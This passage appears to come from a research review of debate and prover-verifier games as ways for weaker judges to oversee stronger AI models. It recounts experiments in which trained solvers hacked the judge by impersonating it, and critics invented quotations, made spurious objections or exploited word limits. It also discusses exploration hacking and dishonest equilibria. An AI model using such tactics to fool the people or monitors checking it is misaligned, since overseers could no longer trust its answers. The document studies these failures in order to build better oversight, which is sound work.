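Later experiments with language models often put the judge at a disadvantage by withholding information. In the usual set-up, described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't, and they can show the judge verified quotations from it. Researchers compare this with consultancy, where a single model has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to argue for. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further.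 *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report such gains in judge accuracy from training the debaters.

Debate might help here only because it supplies quotations. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. An earlier study, led by Kenton in 2024, found that when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate was little better than letting the judge answer alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recounts that accuracy could even fall when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. That would be consistent with debate working best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not much weaker. None of these results test whether an honest strategy is missing, because a debater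 with the story usually has the honest argument available, and the judge is limited by what it hasn't read rather than by its size.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that Kirchner and colleagues (2024) instead repeatedly trained the stronger networks, called provers, to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. Similar training might teach a network that can reach an answer but can't defend it to write a defence that a small verifier can follow. But their training rewarded readable reasoning rather than true conclusions, and it involved no opposing debater.

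The same paper describes a study by Engels and colleagues (2025) of four oversight games. At a fixed difference in Elo rating between the overseer and the system it oversaw, debate had the highest success rate, but success in every game fell as the overseen system grew stronger. A system could have a low rating because it lacks a strategy or just because it was poorly trained.

### Training against a weaker judge

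The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues is the most informative about training. They trained every weight of a capable model on hard mathematics problems and used the true answers only to measure results. The frozen judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The solver started slightly below the judge's accuracy and soon passed it, so the capability gap opened during training.

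For comparison, they also trained the same starting model with the true answers as its reward.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. These figures come from three runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with true answers. The statistics also treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge overstates the certainty of the results. The debate runs used a learning rate a quarter as high and spent only half of each batch on the solver, so slower training could explain some of the delay in reward hacking, though it less obviously explains the higher peak.

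Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

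A model can pretend to be the judge in much the same way on every problem, but it needs different skills for each kind of mathematics problem. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence that this difference matters. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model trained on true answers did much worse on new problems, while the model trained to please the judge lost less of its reward. They conclude that convincing a judge is easier to generalise than solving mathematics. This is worrying for small networks. A trick that works on every problem probably takes little capacity, so a class of networks too small to solve the mathematics might still contain it. Kenton and colleagues didn't train smaller networks, so this is a guess.

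The run with true answers also shows that the network can express a policy that is right 77.3% of the time, so debate's lower peak doesn't come from a lack of capacity to give better answers. It might still come from too little capacity to play both roles with shared weights. Kenton and colleagues mention this possibility and note that separate weights would double the memory needed.

They also told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did, sometimes even mentioning the instruction in its solution. During training it learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. So training can find honest answers even when the solver starts out giving wrong ones, provided it can represent honest answers and they earn more reward. The experiment doesn't test what happens when a network can't represent honest answers, because the instruction changed the solver's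 starting behaviour but not its policy class.

### The word limit

In the early runs without a word limit, the critic's long-winded attacks also made the solver's accuracy collapse. Kenton and colleagues therefore told the critic to keep to 50, 100 or 150 words, and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The limit covers only the text that the judge sees, so the critic's hidden reasoning can be any length.

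The penalty on long-winded critiques deliberately restricts the critic's policy class. Long-winded policies are still available, but the penalty reduces their reward. The critic keeps all of its weights and layers and can look for errors as thoroughly as before, but it has to explain them briefly.

The restriction rules out the long critiques that exploited the judge, but also some honest ones. Suppose a solution fails because two steps, 40 lines apart, make incompatible assumptions. An honest critic may need to quote both steps, show that they conflict and explain why the final answer changes. If that takes 300 words, a critic limited to 100 can only point to the steps and leave the judge to work out the rest, even though the network could express the full critique. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and list less restrictive ways of balancing the game as future work.

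Even within the limit, the critic didn't become honest. It learned to point out skipped steps, which convinced the judge, and to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem was about real or complex numbers. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Kenton and colleagues had instructed it to act as an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, but it ended up with the same habits as a critic instructed to attack. When allowed 150 words, the critic was more aggressive, used bold text and sometimes dominated the game, though the solver's accuracy didn't fall.

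Kenton and colleagues aren't very concerned about the critic's honesty in itself, because a developer would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the ideal critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible for one side. This is a weaker aim than the original hope that both players would be honest in equilibrium. Under this aim, a critic that lacks an honest strategy does no harm as long as its criticism still counts against wrong answers more than right ones.

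The critic also sees the solution before it writes, whereas the solver has to prepare for every possible attack. Limiting the critic's word count offsets this advantage a little.

Restrictions don't always help. In another test without a critic, Kenton and colleagues tried to make judging easier by requiring the solver to write its solution in numbered steps of limited length. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than without this rule. They speculate that following the format used capacity the solver needed for mathematics. If so, a limit can take away a solver's ability to play honestly while leaving the judge's weaknesses as easy to exploit as before.

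### A critic with less room to think

A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues also restricted reasoning. Kenton and colleagues describe it as a similar experiment, in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. The critic repeatedly used strong language to declare correct solutions inadequate, and the judge increasingly rejected them. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver still improved, probably because the judge remained somewhat more likely to accept correct solutions than incorrect ones.

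Wells and colleagues used an easier set of mathematics problems, many of which their starting model could already solve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited reasoning to 768 tokens, so that the model still had something to learn. This limit shrinks the policy class in a different way from the 100-word limit on visible text, because it may stop a critic from finding an error and not just from explaining it fully.

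The critic may therefore produce spurious critiques because it has no room to discover real ones. It may equally produce them because they are the easiest way to earn reward, whether or not it can find real ones. When Wells and colleagues tried a second judge, as capable as the debaters, the same behaviour developed more slowly, which suggests that the judge and the rules are at least part of the cause. Testing the role of capacity would require keeping the judge fixed and repeating the training with different reasoning budgets, such as 768, 3,000 and 12,000 tokens.

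### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues varied reasoning length, but only for the judge. They turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve problems by itself. The number of parameters stayed the same.

A solver facing this weakened judge alone quickly learned to hack it. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, the solver was nearly as accurate as it was with the normal judge and a critic. The reply made no difference with the normal judge, because a single critique was already enough to keep the verdicts accurate.

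The transcripts are less reassuring than the accuracy results. When the judge was weakened, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could reply, it used capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct, but the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did when the solver could not reply.

Allowing a reply also changes what the solver can do. If the critic invents a quotation and the debate then ends, the rules prevent even a solver with unlimited capacity from denying it. An extra round makes that honest defence possible, which may explain why the round matters most when the judge is too weak to look up the quotation itself.

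### A critic trained with the answers

In the main runs, the critic's reward stopped rising fairly early. To find out whether it could do better, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic alone, using true answers and a fixed set of solutions from Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version rewarded the critic for correctly stating whether a solution was right, and the other rewarded it when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading its message.

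The critic learned to recognise right and wrong solutions reasonably well, but was much slower to learn to convince the judge. The network can therefore represent a policy that distinguishes many good solutions from bad ones, and poor critiques in the main runs don't show that the critic couldn't detect the errors.

It is less clear whether the network can also express a policy that makes this judge see the errors. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that arguments may not change its verdict. It's also possible that no short message could have convinced such a weak judge, in which case even an ideal critic would fail. The game makes the critic's task harder because the judge rules only on the final answer. A judge that accepts that step 12 is wrong may still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer is wrong too.

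### When the critic knows more than the judge

A critic is useful only if it recognises errors that the judge would miss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests this with five pairs of existing models, without training them. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy of it acted as the critic, and the weaker model judged. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no private information.

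The researchers measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by agreeing with everything. The table compares debate with a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its own answer. The last column shows how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the answer itself instead of summarising the debaters' claims.

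| Debaters and judge | Task | Problems each could solve alone | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% and 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
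| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

For debate to help, the critic had to be better at classifying answers as right or wrong than the judge was when it saw only the answer, and the judge had to check the critic's objections rather than take the critic's word for them. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges that had heard the critic scored within three points of the critic's score. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at classifying answers than the judge.

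A difference in size didn't guarantee a useful critic. Going by the numbers in the models' names, the debater was about 3.5 times as large as the judge in the code pair that benefited from debate. It was six times as large in the gpt-oss pair and almost nine times as large in the weaker Qwen pair, and debate did nothing in either. The critic also has to be better than the judge at finding wrong answers, and in those two pairs it wasn't.

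Being better at checking than at solving wasn't enough to make a critic useful either. All five debaters were better at checking, including the two whose critiques didn't help. A model that solved 65% of problems might classify 80% of answers correctly, but that doesn't help a judge that can already classify 80% correctly.

Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, debate reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the share of right answers that the judge rejected. In the earlier notation, *c* rose while *g* stayed about the same. By contrast, the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained raised both, until a word limit stopped them. The critic here could agree with the proposer and both could win, so it had little reason to attack good answers. These results are for a critic that tries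 to help, and they might not hold if a developer rewarded it for winning.

This probably also explains why rebuttals made little difference here. The judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. Rebuttals help to correct invented objections, and these critics seldom invented any.

The experiment tested only five pairs, and in each one the two conditions either both held or both failed, so it can't show which matters more. The gain also depended on the judge's prompt, falling from 14.0 points to 7.3 for the larger Qwen pair when the prompt was simpler. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added mathematics problems and described the condition as a level of capability that the judge must reach. That may be a different explanation of the same results, because the judge that benefited on code was also the strongest of the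 three code judges. Pairing gpt-oss-20B with a much better critic would help separate the two explanations. If the judge still ignored the critic, the judge's own ability would be the obstacle.

Every pair also came from a single family of models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* raises the possibility that a critic from the same family as the judge misses the same errors. A critic from another family might notice different errors, even if it were no larger.

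A critic that can't beat the judge may lack the honest strategy for its role, since even an honest critic has to be able to find the flaw. But these critics were only prompted. The experiment with true answers showed that training can bring out an ability to classify solutions, so a weak critic's score measures how well it performs when prompted, not the best it could do with training.

### Choosing the best of many critiques

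Generating many attempts and keeping the best is one way to look for better play without training. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* applied this to both the solver and the critic. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. When the solver could reply, it also wrote 20 rebuttals to every critique, for a total of more than 50,000 messages per question. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the results. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the critic used the most damaging of, say, ten critiques and the solver used the solution that best survived them.

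They tried this on 28 programming, logic and formal proof questions that Sonnet usually got wrong. On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's opinion alone made the winning solutions less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this. But choosing the critic's best attempt out of ten made almost no further difference on average in any of the three areas.

Kenton and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite. In their preliminary runs, a critic that didn't train was no better than no critic, so they considered it essential to train both players. The two results may be compatible. Choosing among 50 solutions to one question can't teach the solver a trick that works on every question, but months of training, or even a few hundred steps, might. A fixed critic could be good enough against the best of ten solutions and still fail against a solver that has trained for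 a long time to get past it. Arcadia Alignment also suggest that a stronger critic might matter only when the solver faces more pressure to win.

The differences between questions are more relevant to missing strategies than the averages are. On five of the ten programming questions, choosing a better critique helped because some critiques contained a specific input on which the program would fail. On another question, choosing the most persuasive critique made things worse. Even the best critiques of that program contained no such input. In them, the critic objected to the program's search method, tried a few examples that all came out right, and then insisted that some other example would fail. The program was wrong, so the critic was defending the truth without any support for it, like the player in the earlier matrix game who can only state the bare truth.

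In one successful critique, the judge rewarded a true conclusion that rested on a false calculation. The program was supposed to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching path. The critic tested it on three points in a row, starting from the middle. The program's formula gave 6, the critic said that the right value was 4, and the judge was then certain that the program was wrong. The right value is 5, because the first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more on average. Another critique of the same program miscalculated the value as 6, concluded that the formula had passed the test, and had much less success with the judge. The winning critic was honest if honesty means correctness, but not if honesty requires its computation to support what it says.

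It's hard to tell whether Sonnet lacked the capacity to find a proper counterexample. The researchers had turned off its hidden reasoning to save money, so the critic had to look for errors while it was writing. It often raised a supposed flaw and then found that it wasn't one, by which time the judge had stopped trusting it. Its instructions also forbade it to concede, which ruled out an honest admission that it had found nothing. A critic with a few thousand tokens of private reasoning might have found the failing input. If a good critique turns up once in a thousand attempts, a sample of 50 will usually miss it, even though training might make such critiques common.

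One test in this study varied the solver's own capacity. The researchers removed the critic and gave the solver extra reasoning, as long as the longest debate transcript. The solver's accuracy rose in all three areas. In two of them, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest still lowered accuracy, so the extra reasoning had not removed the reward for persuasive wrong answers. On formal proofs, extra reasoning helped more than debate did, which suggests that the difficulty there was mainly in finding a proof. The test changed only the length of written reasoning, so changing the parameter count or depth might have other effects.

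### People and weaker models as judges

All of the 2026 experiments so far used a language model as the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, compares language-model judges with human ones. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 questions about scientific and technological developments, such as whether there are safety concerns about mirror life. The researchers assigned one copy the true statement and the other the false one, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. Across several versions of the experiment, 507 people took part, and about half of them began with a false belief about the topic.

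| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes were statistically significant for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma, but not for the other two. People didn't improve when they questioned a single consultant instead of reading a debate.

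Gemma, a small model with about four billion parameters, started with the right answer on most questions, but after reading both sides its accuracy was close to chance. The debaters on the true and false sides were equally capable, so a lack of capacity on the honest side is unlikely to be the main cause. A weak judge can abandon a correct answer because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one, and this would happen even if training had produced a perfectly honest debater.

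The size of the capability gap between debater and judge doesn't by itself explain the results for people and the stronger models. People were presumably further from Opus than any of the proprietary models, yet they gained the most. The researchers suggest that debate helps when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The models had probably met most of these facts in training, so they had less to learn from a debate and more accuracy to lose. The researchers also point out that people and language models differ in more than capability, and that the experiments didn't vary the gap directly. The debates were short, the researchers wrote the statements without having experts check them, and the debaters weren't trained to win. A debater trained against people might find weaknesses that Opus never tried to exploit.

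Using several judges could make up for the weakness of a single judge. When small groups of people voted, with more confident members' votes counting for more, their accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after. Panels of AI judges did not improve reliably when they grew from three members to seven.

The AI panels also tended to follow the majority when their members discussed the debate. The researchers had given some judges a true belief about the topic and others a false one. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed several models and personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, though the experiment can't show whether the models or the personas made the difference. The results for identical copies are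 still a reason to doubt that a developer can make up for a judge's limited capacity by running more copies of it, since every copy is limited to the same range of tests.

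## Telling a missing strategy from one that training did not find

A network that lies after training may be unable to represent an honest strategy, or training may have failed to find one. A single setting of the weights that produces honest play is enough to show that the network can represent such a strategy. To show that it can't, researchers have to rule out every setting. Training tries only a tiny fraction of them, so even a thousand runs that all end in dishonesty wouldn't prove that the network can't represent an honest strategy.

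The question is easier to study in games where researchers already know the honest strategy, because they can write examples of honest play and recognise it when a network produces it. Most of the relevant experiments use prover-verifier games, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier of a particular claim, whether or not it is true. The prover has Alice's role and the verifier has the judge's. These games often have no critic, and the verifier usually learns too.

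### One failure, several causes

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) analysed a tiny game of this kind in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. The prover sees a 0 or a 1 and always wants the verifier to answer 1. The verifier wants to name the right digit but sees only the prover's message. The prover can send the true digit or a blank, but never the false digit. Both players can express the honest protocol, in which the prover sends a 1 whenever it sees a 1 and the verifier answers 1 only after receiving a 1.

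Gradient descent provably finds the honest protocol if the players learn simultaneously. But if the prover commits first and allows for how the verifier will respond, gradient descent ends with the prover sending only blanks. This happens because the prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gives to 1, which is large when the verifier confidently rejects. If the messages reveal the digit and the verifier becomes 99% sure of the right answer, the prover's loss in base-2 logarithms is almost zero when the digit is 1 but 6.6 when it is 0, an average of 3.3. If the prover sends only blanks, the verifier is 50% sure of each answer and the loss is always 1.

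The honest strategy was available to the prover, and training found what the game rewarded, so the fault was in the game. Someone who saw only the blanks might conclude instead that the prover could not communicate. Committing first isn't always harmful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice commit first to get honest play, but in their game an opposing critic responds, rather than the judge.

In a larger game from *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), the players had to decide whether two graphs, each with about ten points joined by lines, were the same graph drawn differently. One honest method is for the verifier to pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. When the verifier could exchange several messages with one prover, it learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly. Three other protocols brought no improvement.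 One of them doesn't let the verifier send messages, so it can't ask for the matching point, however large its network is. The other two have a second prover, which Hammond and Adam-Day think makes the method harder to learn. Accuracy scores alone can't distinguish a protocol that rules out the method from one that makes it harder to learn.

The training procedure can also be at fault. In Hammond and Adam-Day's second experiment, GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini was the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Over eight rounds, they trained both models on conversations that had ended in a correct verdict. In debate, and when the verifier worked alone, it started out rejecting too many programs. Its correct verdicts were therefore mostly rejections, and training on them made it reject even more. When they replaced some of its verdicts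 with the true answers during training, the verifier working alone became much more accurate. The number of programs it misjudged on all ten attempts also fell in every protocol. The models could therefore express better policies than the original training had found.

### Imitating honest play

A direct test is to train a network of the same size to imitate honest transcripts, then check whether it plays honestly on new questions. If it does, its policy class contains an honest strategy for questions of that kind, and a lack of capacity can't explain why training for reward led to dishonesty. The developer can then train this honest network for reward. If it stays honest, the original run probably failed to find the strategy. If it becomes dishonest, the judge or the rules probably reward dishonesty.

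If the network can't learn to imitate the transcripts, the honest strategy may be missing, but this result is much less reliable. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a transformer with 8 layers and 6.3 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and to prove its answer. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, here 1 and −1, because 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. The verifier is a short program that checks this sum and whether 53 divides both numbers. Only the greatest common divisor can pass both checks, so the verifier rejects every wrong answer. If the network can't play honestly, it fails to give a valid proof rather than deceiving the verifier.

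| How the network trained | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| On answers alone | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| On honest transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| On honest transcripts, then for reward | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| On honest transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After imitating honest transcripts, a network with 6.3 million parameters answered nearly every test question correctly but could prove its answers to only about 60% of them. A network of the same size could prove its answers to 78.3% of the questions when Amit and colleagues rewarded it for proofs that the verifier accepted. Networks of this size can therefore represent better policies than the one imitation found.

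Imitation can miss honest strategies that the network could represent. Each answer has many valid proofs (4 and −5 also work for 212 and 159), but a transcript shows only one, and another kind may be easier for the network to produce. Details of the set-up, such as the number base, also matter. When Amit and colleagues tried 68 bases, those with more distinct prime factors led to more valid proofs, but only by a few percentage points.

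Training for reward has a different weakness. Amit and colleagues' method updates the network only when the verifier accepts a proof, so a network that never produces a valid proof has nothing to learn from, even if its class contains a perfect prover. Their network had first been trained by imitation and could already prove some of its answers, though fewer than half. Improving it through reward still took four million training steps and more than a month, compared with 100,000 steps for imitation.

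Amit and colleagues also prove a theorem that shows when failed imitation would be conclusive. They assume that the chance of reproducing an honest transcript is a concave function of the weights, so training can't get stuck at weights that are only locally best. They also assume that some setting of the weights, within a fixed distance of the starting point, proves nearly every answer. Given enough examples, imitation then produces a network that proves nearly every answer on average. If the chance really were concave and imitation still failed with enough examples, the honest strategy would have to be missing or too far from the starting point. But the chance generally isn't concave for neural networks, so a failed run could have gotten stuck even if an honest strategy was close enough to find.

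One defense of the assumption that some set of weights implements an honest strategy relies on proofs that transformers can carry out any computation. Those proofs concern transformers in general, so they don't establish that a particular network with 6.3 million parameters is large enough.

Successful imitation can also mislead, because honest transcripts are easiest to get for easy questions. For hard questions, Amit and colleagues suggest choosing the proof first and then building the question around it. Suppose the prover must supply a large prime *p* and the prime factors of *p* − 1. Factoring *p* − 1 could be very hard, but a researcher can instead multiply some primes together, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. They acknowledge that the network may learn the patterns of this construction rather than a method that works on other questions.

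### Freezing one player and training the other

Buhl and colleagues propose training Bob further while keeping Alice's policy fixed. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, they would count this as evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking (avoiding high-reward strategies during training). The same test can help identify missing strategies, but the result mostly concerns the player who continues to train.

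In the earlier matrix game, Alice fabricated every answer and won 60% of debates against a Bob who never refuted her. Suppose a developer freezes this Alice and keeps training Bob. If her win rate falls to zero, Bob has learned to refute her, so his strategy class included refutation and the original training failed to find it. If her win rate stays at 60%, his class may not include refutation, or training may have failed to find it again. In both cases, the developer doesn't know whether Alice could have supported the truth.

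To find out, the developer should freeze Bob and train Alice. Supported truth wins 80% of the time against Bob's generic attack, so if Alice starts to use it, her earlier training had failed to find it. A higher win rate alone doesn't show this, since she may have found a new way to exploit the judge. If her win rate doesn't rise, her network may be unable to represent the honest strategy, or she may be stuck at a local peak.

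An Alice who passes the test Buhl and colleagues propose may still be dishonest. If she can't support the truth, she may have settled on a mixed strategy in which she fabricates one time in three. She keeps lying even after Bob has learned his best replies to that strategy, when more training can't reduce her reward.

Anil and colleagues used a similar test on the verifier, freezing it and training the prover for another 500 steps in the one-digit game. A verifier that had trained against a self-interested prover still rejected every false claim. One that had trained with a prover whose only goal was to help it answer correctly now accepted every false claim. Both verifiers had the same architecture, so the second one's weakness came from its training, not its size. Its accuracy during training wouldn't have revealed this, because a verifier can do well by learning a helpful prover's habits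 without checking anything.

How much this test shows depends on the opponent. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) requires only that no deceptive prover from the same family of models can fool the verifier. That is enough if the developer only ever uses provers from that family, but a larger prover might still fool the verifier. Anil and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which an optimiser adjusted the messages directly to make the verifier accept. The messages no longer had to be ones that some network could produce, so the prover's policy class did not limit the test.

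They repeated both tests with small images that contained either a red or a blue plus sign. The prover always argued for blue, and the verifier could look at only part of the image. The verifier learned to use the prover's messages to find the plus, and it rejected about 99% of false claims, even when the messages were optimised to fool it. Optimisers can get stuck too, so there may still be messages that would fool it.

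### Comparing networks of different sizes

If networks trained with the same critic and judge always end up dishonest below a certain size and become honest above it, the smaller ones may be unable to represent an honest strategy. If dishonesty is about equally common at every size, the cause is more likely to be the judge or the training method, although all of the networks could be too small.

The main problem with this test is that larger networks are often easier to train. Anil and colleagues tried layers of 32 and 100 units in the one-digit game and found the larger width "crucial". The smaller network can easily represent the rule of sending a 1 when given a 1 and a blank when given a 0, so the extra width must have helped training find that rule.

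It helps to choose a task for which theory predicts the minimum network size. Hammond and Adam-Day did this with their graphs. A standard method for telling two graphs apart labels every point, then repeatedly updates each label using those of neighbouring points. Part of their network can carry out one round of this method per layer. They controlled how many rounds the graphs required, so they could limit how well a verifier with too few layers could do alone.

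They then varied the verifier's width and number of layers, with ten training runs per configuration. Only the larger verifiers solved the task. A trained prover helped most when the verifier couldn't solve the task by itself but could after learning which questions to ask. This is good evidence that interaction can make up for a judge's missing capacity. It is less informative about missing honest strategies in Alice, because the experiment didn't vary the size of the prover.

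Repeated runs at each size are important because networks with identical architectures can learn qualitatively different solutions, as AISI notes. Some memorise their training examples, for instance, while others learn a general rule. In the plus-sign game, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and Anil and colleagues reported the best of four runs. With only one run at each size, a small network that happened to train badly could be mistaken for one too small to represent the strategy. AISI lists as an open question whether learning theory can detect that a model has stopped at a local minimum.

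A developer can also combine this test with imitation by training a smaller network on transcripts from a large network that plays honestly. If the smaller network learns to play honestly, it had enough capacity all along.

### Varying the length of reasoning

The last test keeps the number of parameters and layers fixed and changes how much the network may write before it answers. If extra reasoning makes the network honest, the honest strategy may not have been available under the shorter limit. If extra reasoning makes no difference, the network may lack facts that reasoning cannot supply, it may not have learned to use the longer limit, or the judge may reward dishonesty however long the network reasons.

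In the experiment by Amit and colleagues, the proofs come from Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides one number by another and keeps the remainder. When the transcripts included some of these steps before the proof, the share of questions with a valid proof rose from 60.3% to 96.0%.

The intermediate steps could have helped in two ways. They let the network do more computation before it gives the proof, which makes more policies available. They also show it how to work out the proof, which makes a good policy easier to find. Amit and colleagues found that networks trained on more written steps produced more valid proofs. A network that had learned only to carry out the algorithm in writing could have proved only the answers that the algorithm reaches within the permitted number of steps. All of the networks did better than this, so they must have done some of the work without writing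 it down. This suggests that the steps helped partly by making a good policy easier to find.

Li, Liu and colleagues used a control in which a network learns to predict the steps without writing them. The same control could separate the two effects here too. It would help show how much of the gap between 78.3% and 96.0% the network could not close without written steps.

Researchers can also vary size and reasoning together. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) compares transformers of four sizes on a task based on logic puzzles, with and without the option to correct their answers after feedback from a verifier. If a small network with more attempts matched a large one with a single attempt, the small one would probably have lacked computation rather than stored knowledge. But depth and width increase together in this experiment, from 3 layers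 and a width of 48 in the smallest network to 8 layers and a width of 512 in the largest, so the comparison can't show which of them matters.

### Bringing an honest strategy within reach

The remedy depends on the cause. If the network can represent an honest strategy but training missed it, better examples or a different training method may be enough. If the network cannot represent one, the developer can try to undermine one of the first three premises of the argument for systematic dishonesty. The fourth premise, that training selects policies for their payoff, is harder to give up because oversight games depend on this selection.

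**Rewarding abstention** means that a misleading policy no longer earns more than the best truthful one. It adds no capacity, so the developer gets fewer lies but no more answers to hard questions. This drawback can also grow over time. AISI points out that when a model abstains, its responses to difficult inputs disappear from training. If a network abstains on a question it could learn to answer honestly, it never tries the honest answer, so training never reinforces it and a strategy the network could express goes unused. A developer could occasionally require an answer, without penalising admitted guesses, to check whether the network has improved.

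Longer reasoning or tools can give a policy class an honest strategy that it would otherwise lack. Euclid's algorithm takes only a few lines of code, so a network that could run code would need to learn only when to use it and how to copy the result. Longer reasoning requires more computation for every answer, and Amit and colleagues limited the number of written steps to keep the text from getting too long for their network. In their theorem, doubling the number of tokens the prover sends also quadruples the number of training examples that guarantees success. This bound may be very pessimistic, since adding written steps in the experiment led to far more valid proofs from the same number of training steps. A more serious problem is that a dishonest player can use the same resources, for example by using 10,000 extra tokens to look for an error that the judge will miss.

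**Splitting the work** between networks can also bring an honest strategy within their capacity, because each network then has a smaller job. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes keeping a solver fixed and training a separate translator to turn its solutions into a form the verifier can check, with the requirement that the answer stay the same. This could suit a network like the one Amit and colleagues trained, which computed nearly every greatest common divisor correctly but often failed to prove its answer.

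The drawback is that this requires a second network and adds another opportunity for error. If the solver's answer is wrong, the translator has nothing true to prove. A perfect verifier would reject any argument the translator wrote, but with a fallible verifier, training might teach the translator to invent a convincing one. The translator also can't supply a checkable argument where none exists, such as when the solver relied on intuition formed from thousands of examples. Splitting the question itself into smaller questions works badly when the argument is fragile, for the reasons given earlier.

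Giving the critic more capacity can let it expose misleading policies often enough that they no longer earn Alice more reward. Admitting a guess can then earn her more than bluffing, although she still can't express any honest answer that she couldn't express before. A critic with more parameters can't share Alice's weights, so the developer has to train and store another network. Giving the critic longer private reasoning avoids this but makes every debate slower. In both cases, the critic may also need a word limit to keep it from defeating honest answers.
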